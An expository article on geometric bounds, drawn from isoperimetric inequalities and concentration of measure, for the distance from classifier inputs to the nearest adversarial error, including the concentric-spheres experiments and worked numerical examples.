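# Isoperimetric and capacity-based bounds on the distance from inputs to a classifier's decision boundary

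## What does it mean to bound an input's distance to a decision boundary?

A classifier assigns one of a fixed list of labels to each input, which is a list of $n$ numbers such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. This rule divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each label, though a region may come in several pieces. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so the label changes there. An input close to the boundary can get a different label after a small change. Isoperimetric and capacity-based bounds describe how close inputs must lie to the boundary, or how exposed they are to it, given some fact about the size of the regions.

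Interest in the question grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that barely visible changes to correctly classified images could make a network misclassify them. They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the term now covers any misclassified input that lies close to a correctly classified one.

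Two measures of the distance between inputs are common. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an l-infinity limit of 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 0.01. Such a limit makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, but neither distance is a model of human vision.

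### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier gives a point $(x_1, x_2)$ the label A when $3x_1 + 4x_2 > 10$ and the label B otherwise. The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$. The input $(4, 2)$, whose true label is A, has a weighted sum of 20, which is 10 above the threshold. Dividing this excess by the length of the weight vector $(3, 4)$, which is 5, gives an l2 distance of 2, and the nearest boundary point is $(2.8, 0.4)$. Lowering both coordinates by the same amount $t$ reaches the boundary when $20 - 7t = 10$, so the l-infinity distance is $t \approx 1.43$.

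The same method works for any flat boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The l2 distance is $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the length of $w$, and the l-infinity distance is the same quantity divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The two distances are similar in two dimensions but can differ greatly in many dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ numbers per image. If all the weights have the same size, the l-infinity distance is the l2 distance divided by $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. A boundary at l2 distance 0.5 is then at l-infinity distance 0.009 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

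### Three distances

Researchers use "distance to the boundary" for at least three quantities, and a bound on one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The error set $E$ contains the inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. Around a given clean input $x_0$, these are all the points that get a label other than $x_0$'s true class. The clean-point distance $d(x_0, E)$ is the distance from that single input to the nearest point of $E$, which is 2 in the example.

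The average distance over the data depends on both the classifier and the distribution of inputs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness as the mean l2 length of the smallest change that flips an input's label. The margin of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is instead the minimum distance over the training points. Experimenters more often report adversarial robustness at size $\epsilon$, which is the fraction of inputs with $d(x, E) > \epsilon$. The median distance over the data is the $\epsilon$ at which this fraction falls to one half.

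A small problem from the same paper shows that we can learn little about this average from accuracy. The inputs are square images with $d$ pixels, each showing one vertical or one horizontal line. Vertical-line images have a tiny amount $a$ added to every pixel, and horizontal-line images have $a$ subtracted. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by total brightness while ignoring the lines. Every image lies at distance $\sqrt{d}\,a$ from this classifier's boundary. With 25 pixels and $a = 0.02$, the distance is 0.1, whereas turning a vertical-line image into a horizontal-line one takes a change of at least 2.8. Fawzi and his co-authors showed that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average distance on this task.

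The noisy-copy distance is measured from noisy copies of a single clean input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added random Gaussian noise to an image many times, estimated the distance from each copy to the nearest misclassified point, and took the median. Copies that were already misclassified counted as distance zero.

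For a flat boundary, the noisy-copy distance equals the clean-point distance, since noise moves a copy towards the boundary as often as away from it. For a curved boundary, the two generally differ. Suppose the errors around a point in the plane are everything outside a circle of radius 2 centred on it, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The clean point is 2 away from the nearest error, but the median noisy copy is only 0.82 away. If instead the only errors fill a disc of radius 0.5 whose edge is 2 away from the clean point, the median noisy copy is further away than the clean point, at about 2.2. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the theorem behind much of what follows, limits the noisy-copy distance, so a clean image may in principle be unusually far from every error even when its noisy copies are not.

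### Which perturbed inputs count as errors

Theorems about adversarial examples differ on a point that looks like a technicality and isn't. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use. Let $f$ be the classifier, $c$ the true labelling, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the perturbed one. Under the prediction-change definition, $x'$ is adversarial if $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Under the error-region definition it is adversarial if $f(x') \neq c(x')$, which means that the classifier is really wrong about the perturbed point. (A further variant compares $f(x')$ with $c(x)$, the true label of the original. This is the usual scoring rule in experiments, and it is what $E$ means around a clean input.)

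In the earlier example with the point $(4, 2)$, suppose the true border between A and B is the parallel line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$, at distance 3 from the point. Moving the point straight towards the two lines by 2.5 gives an adversarial example under both definitions, because the classifier answers B where the truth is still A. Moving it by 3.5 also changes the prediction, but the new prediction is correct because the point is now in B. If the true border were the classifier's line, the classifier would make no errors, but its prediction would still change at distance 2.

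The definitions agree when the classifier labels $x$ correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Both conditions mostly hold for imperceptible changes to photographs, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. For large perturbations the definitions can disagree. The error-region definition is then hard to test because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, true labels for the perturbed points are usually unavailable.

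The choice of definition also determines whether a theorem requires the classifier to make mistakes. The typical proof takes a set of known size and shows that most inputs lie near it. Under the error-region definition, this set is the error region and its size is the error rate, so the theorem gives no bound when the error rate is zero. Under the prediction-change definition, the set for a given class is everything the classifier assigns to other classes. With three or more classes, this set fills more than half of the space for every class except perhaps one, regardless of the classifier's accuracy, so a theorem using this definition can apply even to a perfect classifier.

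Real inputs may occupy only a thin part of the space, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) stresses, so a classifier can label all of them correctly and still misclassify points just outside that part. The brightness classifier above makes no mistakes on its images, but subtracting slightly more than $a$ from every pixel of a vertical-line image changes its output to "horizontal", even though the line is still vertical.

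### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on the distance means that some error must lie within a certain radius of the input. Finding an adversarial example at distance 2.3 proves that $d(x_0, E) \leq 2.3$ for that input and that classifier. Isoperimetric theorems give upper bounds without finding an example. They use only the size of the error set, so they hold for every classifier with that error rate, but they concern typical inputs and don't identify which particular ones are close to an error.

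A lower bound means that no error lies within the radius. A proof of such a bound is usually called a certificate, and the radius it covers is called a certified radius. The simplest kind uses the margin, the gap between the score of the true class and that of a rival. If the margin is $m$ and cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, no point closer than $m/L$ can get the rival's label. In the example, the margin is 10 and $L$ is 5, so the certified radius is 2, which is exact. If we knew only that $L$ was at most 8, we would certify a radius of 1.25, which is correct but smaller than the true distance. For deep networks, the easily computed values of $L$ come from multiplying together each layer's worst-case rate of change, and they are often much too large.

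The true distance therefore lies between the largest certified radius and the size of the smallest perturbation found to change the classification. An attack may fail even when an error exists nearby, and an input without a certificate may still be robust.

### Estimating the distance in practice

For a neural network, the exact distance is hard to compute. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we know which units are passing their values on, the network is linear and the calculation is as easy as in two dimensions. But $k$ units allow up to $2^k$ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in polynomial time in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*,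 proved the same for the question of whether a differently labelled point exists within a given distance. Approximating the distance is also hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), when distance is measured by summing the coordinate changes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons unless P = NP.

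Experimenters mostly search instead. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It needs a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network does badly on the true label $y$. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of the input, and repeat

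$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each coordinate moves by a step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the point back if it has moved too far from the input. The estimated distance is the distance to the nearest error found. Because that error is real, the estimate is an upper bound on the true distance.

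The distance an attack finds can be larger than the true distance to the boundary. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched. This suggests that PGD rarely misses a point with much higher loss, though all the runs could be missing the same one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared a related gradient attack with an exact solver on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On inputs where the solver finished, the attack's l-infinity distances were about 12 percent too long on average. In many cases the true nearest error was 30 or 40 percent closer than the one the attack found. The gradient had at first led away from the nearest error, and random restarts did not help much.

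Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on more than 2,000 images from each of two datasets, this time keeping the best result from a pool of seven attacks. The average excess fell to between 2 and 5 percent. This is reassuring, but an exact solver can only handle small networks (theirs had at most about 80,000 parameters), and attacks on large ones could overestimate the distance by more.

Two training methods are often used to push the boundary away from the data. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version that an attack such as PGD can find within a set distance. Carlini and colleagues used a solver to measure the true distance to the boundary for a small network. In the cases it could settle both before and after adversarial training, the average distance grew by a factor of 4.2, so the gain on that network was not an artefact of weak attacks. Noise augmentation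 takes less computation because it needs no search. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each training image, choosing the noise level at random for each one, up to a fixed maximum.

### Length and direction in high dimension

Intuition from two or three dimensions is misleading for random noise in high dimensions. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $n$ coordinates, the squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ terms, each with mean $\sigma^2$, so the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.07, so nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius 5.54 centered on the image.

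However, the noise's component in any one direction fixed in advance has standard deviation 0.1, whatever $n$ is. If a flat boundary lies at distance 0.5 from the image, the noise is eleven times as long as that distance, but it crosses the boundary only when its component toward the boundary exceeds five standard deviations. This happens about three times in ten million draws. An adversary can cross the boundary with a change of length just over 0.5 by putting the whole change in that direction.

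Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can tolerate random noise longer than the adversarial distance by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the same discrepancy in neural networks, which have curved boundaries. One small network they tested classified handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. Adversarial changes with an average l2 length of about 1.6 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of length 2.8 caused no errors, and noise of length 8.4 caused errors on 5 percent of the images.

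## Why does an isoperimetric inequality place most inputs near any sizeable error set?

An isoperimetric inequality gives the smallest boundary that a set of a given size can have. In the oldest example, a disc has the shortest perimeter, $2\sqrt{\pi A}$, of all regions of area $A$ in the plane. In three or more dimensions, a ball has the least surface area for its volume.

Results about distance need the inequality in a different form. The $\epsilon$-expansion of a set $E$, written $E_\epsilon$, is $E$ together with every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. When $\epsilon$ is small, the added points form a thin band around the edge, and the area of the band is about $\epsilon$ times the perimeter. A region with a short perimeter therefore grows slowly, and a disc grows slowest of all. In the exact version that Ford and colleagues give, every plane region satisfies

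$$\mathrm{area}(E_\epsilon) - \mathrm{area}(E) \;\geq\; 2\epsilon\sqrt{\pi\,\mathrm{area}(E)} + \pi\epsilon^2,$$

with equality for a disc. Expanding a disc of area 1 by 0.1 adds 0.39 to its area. The same expansion adds 0.43 to a square of area 1, and 2.05 to a strip that is 10 long and 0.1 wide.

A point belongs to $E_\epsilon$ exactly when it lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $E$. So if $E_\epsilon$ has to be large, many points have to lie close to $E$, whatever the shape of $E$.

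The general case has a short proof from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality of 1887, which Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, states and proves. Write $S + T$ for the set of all sums of a point in $S$ and a point in $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{vol}(S+T)^{1/n} \geq \mathrm{vol}(S)^{1/n} + \mathrm{vol}(T)^{1/n}.$$

The expansion $E_\epsilon$ is the sum of $E$ and a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Let $r$ be the radius of the ball with the same volume as $E$, and let $\kappa$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1. The right-hand side is then $r\kappa^{1/n} + \epsilon\kappa^{1/n} = (r+\epsilon)\kappa^{1/n}$, so $E_\epsilon$ has at least the volume of a ball of radius $r + \epsilon$, which is the expansion of the ball of radius $r$ by $\epsilon$.

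Even the slowest possible expansion is fast in high dimension, because the volume of a ball in $n$ dimensions is proportional to $r^n$. Adding 1 percent to the radius multiplies the volume by about 1.03 in three dimensions and by about 145 in 500. But a claim about "most inputs" requires a probability distribution, because the whole space has infinite volume. The two best-understood cases are the uniform distribution on a sphere and the Gaussian distribution.

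### The sphere

A spherical cap is the part of a sphere that lies on one side of a hyperplane. Around 1920 Paul Lévy found that, among all subsets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the smallest $\epsilon$-expansion for every $\epsilon$, just as a disc does among regions of a given area in the plane. To turn this into a bound on distance, we need to know how fast a cap's $\epsilon$-expansion grows with $\epsilon$.

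The squared coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each has mean $1/n$, and a single coordinate has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is large, the coordinate is also close to Gaussian. The points where it equals 0 form an equator. In three dimensions the coordinate is uniform between $-1$ and 1, so 10 percent of the surface lies at heights within 0.1 of the equator. In 500 dimensions, about 97.5 percent does. The same holds for any choice of axis, so almost all of the sphere lies close to any given equator.

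Now consider a cap that covers 1 percent of the sphere. In three dimensions it is a small patch around the pole, starting at height 0.98. In 500 dimensions almost no surface lies that high, so the cap has to start at height $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.104$ to take in its 1 percent. A point on the equator is then only 0.104 away from the cap. Half of the sphere lies on the cap's side of the equator, so half of all points are at least this close. By Lévy's inequality, at least half of all points are also within 0.104 of any other set that covers 1 percent of the sphere. For comparison, two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. (These are straight-line distances through the interior. A path along the surface is longer by a factor of at most $\pi/2$, as Klartag notes, and at a distance of 0.1 the two are practically equal.)

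Lévy's inequality takes some work to prove in full, but Klartag gives a short argument, due to Gromov and Milman, for a slightly weaker result. It makes clear where the effect comes from. The idea is simplest for the solid ball of radius 1, most of whose volume lies next to its surface when $n$ is large. Let $A$ fill half of the ball, and let $B$ contain the points of the ball that are further than $\epsilon$ from $A$. Pick any $x$ in $A$ and any $y$ in $B$. Because the ball is round and the two points are far apart, their midpoint lies well inside, with squared length at most $1 - \epsilon^2/4$. All such midpoints therefore fit into a smaller ball, which holds a share $(1-\epsilon^2/4)^{n/2}$ of the total volume. But the Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that the midpoints fill at least the geometric mean of the shares of $A$ and $B$. If $b$ is the share of $B$, then

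$$\sqrt{b/2} \leq (1-\epsilon^2/4)^{n/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b \leq 2(1-\epsilon^2/4)^n.$$

For $n = 500$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, fewer than 1 point in 40,000 is further than 0.3 from $A$. Two large sets cannot be far apart, because the midpoints between points of one and points of the other would have to fit in a part of the ball that has almost no volume.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that is not tiny.

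### The Gaussian inequality

Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974, and Borell independently in 1975, proved the corresponding inequality for Gaussian distributions, under which half-spaces expand slowest. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, such as the error set of a linear classifier with two labels.

They derived the result from Lévy's. If we keep only the first $n$ coordinates of each point on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ dimensions, the distribution of these coordinates approaches a standard Gaussian in $n$ dimensions as $N$ grows. The points that land in a given half-space come from a cap on the large sphere, so the slow expansion of caps carries over to half-spaces.

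A calculation in the plane shows how much a set's shape can matter. Each set below has probability 1 percent under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate.

| Shape of the set | Probability after expanding by 1 | Median distance to the set |
|---|---|---|
| Half-plane starting 2.33 from the centre | 9.2% | 2.33 |
| Everything outside a circle of radius 3.03 | 12.6% | 1.86 |
| Disc of radius 0.14 at the centre | 47.9% | 1.04 |

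No set of probability 1 percent can do better than the half-plane in either column.

### Deriving the distance bound

Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and the error set $E$ has probability $\mu$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse, which is negative for probabilities below one half.

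Start with a half-space $H$ of the same probability as $E$. We can take $H$ to be the points whose first coordinate is at most $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. Expanding $H$ by $\epsilon$ moves its edge by $\epsilon$, so $H_\epsilon$ contains the points whose first coordinate is at most $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon$. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the probability of $H_\epsilon$, which is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma)$. Since half-spaces expand slowest, the expansion of $E$ is at least as probable:

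$$P\big(d(x,E) \leq \epsilon\big) \;\geq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Now let $\epsilon^*$ be the median distance to $E$, and suppose $\mu$ is below one half. At $\epsilon = \epsilon^*$ the left-hand side is $1/2$, so the right-hand side is at most $1/2$. This means that $\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon^*/\sigma$ is at most zero, and therefore

$$\epsilon^* \;\leq\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

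If $\mu$ is one half or more, the median distance is zero, because at least half of the inputs are themselves errors.

For $\mu = 1\%$ we have $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, so the median distance to the nearest error is at most $2.33\sigma$. The right-hand side of the expansion inequality equals 0.99 when $-2.33 + \epsilon/\sigma = 2.33$, which gives $\epsilon = 4.65\sigma$ (from the unrounded values). So if 1 percent of inputs are errors, at least 99 percent of inputs lie within $4.65\sigma$ of an error.

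Neither formula contains the dimension $n$. It matters only when the bounds are compared with an input's typical distance from the centre, which is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions that distance is $22.4\sigma$, about ten times the median bound for an error rate of 1 percent. The table gives the bounds for other error rates. Its last column sets $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{500}$, so that the Gaussian is about the size of the 500-dimensional unit sphere.

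| Error rate $\mu$ | Median distance at most | Distance that covers 99% of inputs | Median bound for $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{500}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.28\sigma$ | $3.61\sigma$ | 0.057 |
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | $4.65\sigma$ | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | $3.09\sigma$ | $5.42\sigma$ | 0.138 |
| 1 in a million | $4.75\sigma$ | $7.08\sigma$ | 0.213 |
| 1 in 10 million | $5.20\sigma$ | $7.53\sigma$ | 0.233 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | $9.26\sigma$ | $11.59\sigma$ | 0.414 |

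Fewer errors allow larger distances, but the median bound grows very slowly, roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$ for small $\mu$. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1 percent to one in a million, only doubles the distance that the inequality permits. Doubling it again requires an error rate below $10^{-20}$.

The derivation relies on the strong assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. This holds by construction when the inputs are copies of one image with Gaussian noise added, but when they are the images themselves, it is an assumption about the data. Other data distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a cube or the outputs of a generative model, need their own inequalities.

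### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, compared the theory with trained networks on a task whose data distribution they knew exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer has radius 1.3, a value they chose arbitrarily. The classifier has to tell which of the two equally likely spheres the point is on. Comparing the input's length with 1.15 always gives the right answer.

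The search for errors used a variant of the PGD attack that rescaled the point to its original length after every step, so the point never left its sphere. The true label therefore could not change, and every point the classifier got wrong was a real error. Because the attack could not leave the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce, the search also tested the common hypothesis that adversarial examples arise only because an attack leaves that set.

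Their theorem applies Lévy's inequality to the inner sphere. Let $p \geq 1/2$ be a classifier's accuracy there, and let $d(E)$ be the mean distance from a random point of the inner sphere to the nearest error on it. Then

$$d(E) \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The proof replaces the error set with a cap of the same size, which can only increase the mean distance. Each coordinate is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the cap starts at a height of about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. A typical point has a height near zero, so its distance to the cap is also about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$. This distance, which Gilmer and colleagues plotted as the optimal curve, is the Gaussian bound with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

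The curve describes the median distance, whereas the theorem concerns the mean. The two differ noticeably when errors are common: at an error rate of one half, the curve is at zero, but the mean distance to a hemisphere is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. The difference hardly matters when errors are rare. Gilmer and colleagues checked the curve against actual caps by sampling a million points.

### Sixty networks close to the curve

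The theorem gives an upper bound on the distance, but a network's actual distance could be far smaller. If the errors formed a thin band around an equator, covering 1 percent of the sphere, the median distance would be about 0.03, compared with 0.104 for a cap of the same size. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks come close to the bound.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds: a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a large one with eight layers of 2,000 units and 29 million parameters, and a "quadratic" network described below. They trained each kind on five amounts of data, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and repeated each combination four times with different random starting weights. At several moments during training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million random points, and the mean distance from a point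 to an error by running the attack from 100 points.

The measured distances were always close to the optimal curve for all three architectures. A few were slightly above it, which is impossible for the true distances, but PGD can overestimate them. So within the measurable range, these networks' error sets were nearly as far from typical points as sets of their size can be. Error rates too low to produce any errors in a million samples could not be measured, and many of the networks trained on 10,000 or more points reached such rates as training went on.

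Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on the spheres task, a network on the curve can move its errors further from typical inputs only by making fewer of them. They also concluded that a typical error must lie close to a correctly classified point, because the same inequality applies to the set of such points. In the Gaussian version, if the error rate is 1 percent, at least half of all errors lie within $0.25\sigma$ of a correctly classified input, and more than 95 percent lie within $\sigma$. Nearly every ordinary mistake is thus an adversarial example for some other input. On such data, a detector that looks for signs of tampering has little evidence to use, because the errors an attacker finds are of the same kind as the errors that occur by chance.

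### A network with no observed errors

In one experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points, then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It classified all 20 million correctly, so its error rate was too low for the test to measure. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

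Two-dimensional slices through the input space show how both results can hold. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle halfway between the spheres. In a slice along two directions the attack found, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Such a slice takes up a vanishingly small part of a 500-dimensional sphere, so random test points almost never fall near it.

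The network's exact error rate is unknown, but at a rate of 1 in 10 million the optimal curve is at 0.23, so the measured distance of 0.18 is about three quarters of the maximum. If the true rate is lower, the maximum is higher and the fraction smaller. If the errors formed a cap, a distance of 0.18 would correspond to an error rate of about 3 in 100,000, and the 10 million test points on the inner sphere would have included nearly 300 errors instead of none. The isoperimetric inequality accounts for most of the closeness, but errors this rare could have been further away, so the shape of this network's error set must account for the rest.

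The results during training also support this conclusion. The mean distance soon levelled off near 0.18 and stayed there even as the loss on fresh data fell below $10^{-9}$.

When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors once the network had trained long enough. In 100 dimensions, it continued to find them, at a mean distance of about 0.7. If any errors remained in the lower dimensions, they were harder to find.

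### How a badly warped boundary can make almost no errors

The quadratic network is simple enough that we can read its errors off its weights. It has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, and it adds up the results. After a rotation of the coordinates, its output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1,$$

where $z$ is the rotated input and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers that depend on the weights. The decision boundary $\hat{y} = 0$ is an ellipsoid that extends $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ along axis $i$. For a perfect classifier, the ellipsoid has to fit between the two spheres, so every $\alpha_i$ must lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If some $\alpha_i$ is greater than 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis and causes errors there. If some $\alpha_i$ is less than 0.59, it bulges through the outer sphere.

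Suppose that 250 of the coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so all of them are outside the permitted range. A random point on the inner sphere still has close to half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the weighted sum is close to $0.5 \times 1.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. This is below 1, so the classifier labels the point correctly. An error occurs only if the group with coefficient 1.1 has more than five sixths of the squared length. Its share has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.03, so the threshold is more than ten standard deviations above the mean, and the error rate is below $10^{-31}$. But an adversary who starts from a typical point can reach an error by moving a distance of about 0.36 in the right direction.

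Trained networks showed the same pattern. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on a fixed set of a million points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, even though most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, but a figure caption gives 394 and $10^{-11}$, perhaps because the numbers come from different training runs.

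The error rates are rough estimates. Gilmer and colleagues wrote a random point on the inner sphere as $u/|u|$, where $u$ has independent standard normal coordinates, so an error occurs when $\sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)u_i^2 > 0$. They treated this sum as a normal variable with mean $m = \sum_i(\alpha_i - 1)$ and variance $s^2 = 2\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)^2$, which gives an error rate of $\Phi(m/s)$. A normal approximation can be far off for such rare events. In the example with coefficients 1.1 and 0.5, it gives about $10^{-18}$, more than ten trillion times the true rate.

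A model can ignore most of its input and still be very accurate. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that sums the squares of only 38 percent of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of about $10^{-14}$. A network therefore needs much less capacity to make very few errors than to make none.

### Removing the errors altogether

Training can produce a classifier with no errors on this task. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on 50 million fresh points instead of a fixed set of one million, all 500 coefficients ended up between 0.59 and 1. The decision boundary then lay between the two spheres, and neither sphere contained any adversarial examples.

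More data was not enough for every architecture. The ReLU network with a mean distance of 0.18 had trained on as many points as the quadratic network. The quadratic network had an advantage because its boundary is always an ellipsoid, and the correct boundary is also an ellipsoid.

In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network from a perfect solution, with every coefficient correct, and then trained it in the usual way. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss on the worst points rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall when the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if the boundary moves through one of the spheres in places where random points almost never land.

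## For which data distributions is every classifier vulnerable?

Gilmer and colleagues chose the distribution of their data, so they knew it exactly. Nobody knows the distribution of natural photographs, so other researchers have looked for weaker assumptions that still imply that typical inputs lie near an error.

### Images spread through a cube

Pixel brightnesses usually run from 0 to 1, so an image of $n$ numbers is a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered classes that have a probability density on this cube. Let $U$ be the maximum density of a class. $U$ is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 2 for a class spread evenly over half of it.

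Suppose a classifier gives this class's label to at most half of the cube. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified already or lies within l2 distance $\epsilon$ of a point with another label, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(The theorem as printed has $2\pi$ in the exponent instead of $\pi$. The proof gives $\pi$, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note the slip.)

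The proof needs an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, where the slowest-expanding shapes are not known in general. Shafahi and his co-authors borrowed the Gaussian inequality instead. If we apply $\Phi$ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector, we get a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.4$, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. Any two Gaussian points within $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon$ of each other therefore land within $\epsilon$ of each other in the cube. If a set $A$ fills at least half of the cube, it follows that

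$$\mathrm{vol}(A_\epsilon) \geq \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon).$$

Let $A$ be the set of points the classifier labels differently. The safe points, those outside $A_\epsilon$, fill at most $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon)$ of the cube, which is less than $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$. A region of volume $v$ can hold at most $Uv$ of the class's probability, and this gives the theorem.

For $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, at least 99.3 percent of inputs are misclassified or within distance 1 of another label. The formula does not contain $n$, but distances within the cube grow with $n$. In 3072 dimensions, two random points of the cube are typically 22.6 apart, and opposite corners are 55.4 apart.

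If every class had $U = 1$, no classifier could tell them apart, because they would all have the same distribution. If ten classes divide the cube evenly without overlapping, each has $U = 10$, and the guarantee at distance 1 falls to 93 percent. The guarantee holds even for a classifier that makes no errors on the data.

The same argument works on the unit sphere, with density measured relative to the uniform distribution. If a class has peak density $V$, at least a fraction $1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$ of it is either misclassified or within distance $\epsilon$, measured along the surface, of a point that the classifier labels differently. For $n = 500$, $V = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this fraction is about 90 percent.

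### Why the density assumption carries the argument

Suppose the images of a class use only the lower half of the brightness range in each of 3072 coordinates. The class then fits into a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the cube's volume, so $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$. With $U = 2^{3072}$, the lower bound on the probability is negative, and therefore uninformative, for every $\epsilon$ below 26.0. The smaller cube that holds the class has a diagonal of only 27.7, so the bound becomes informative only at distances about as large as the width of the class.

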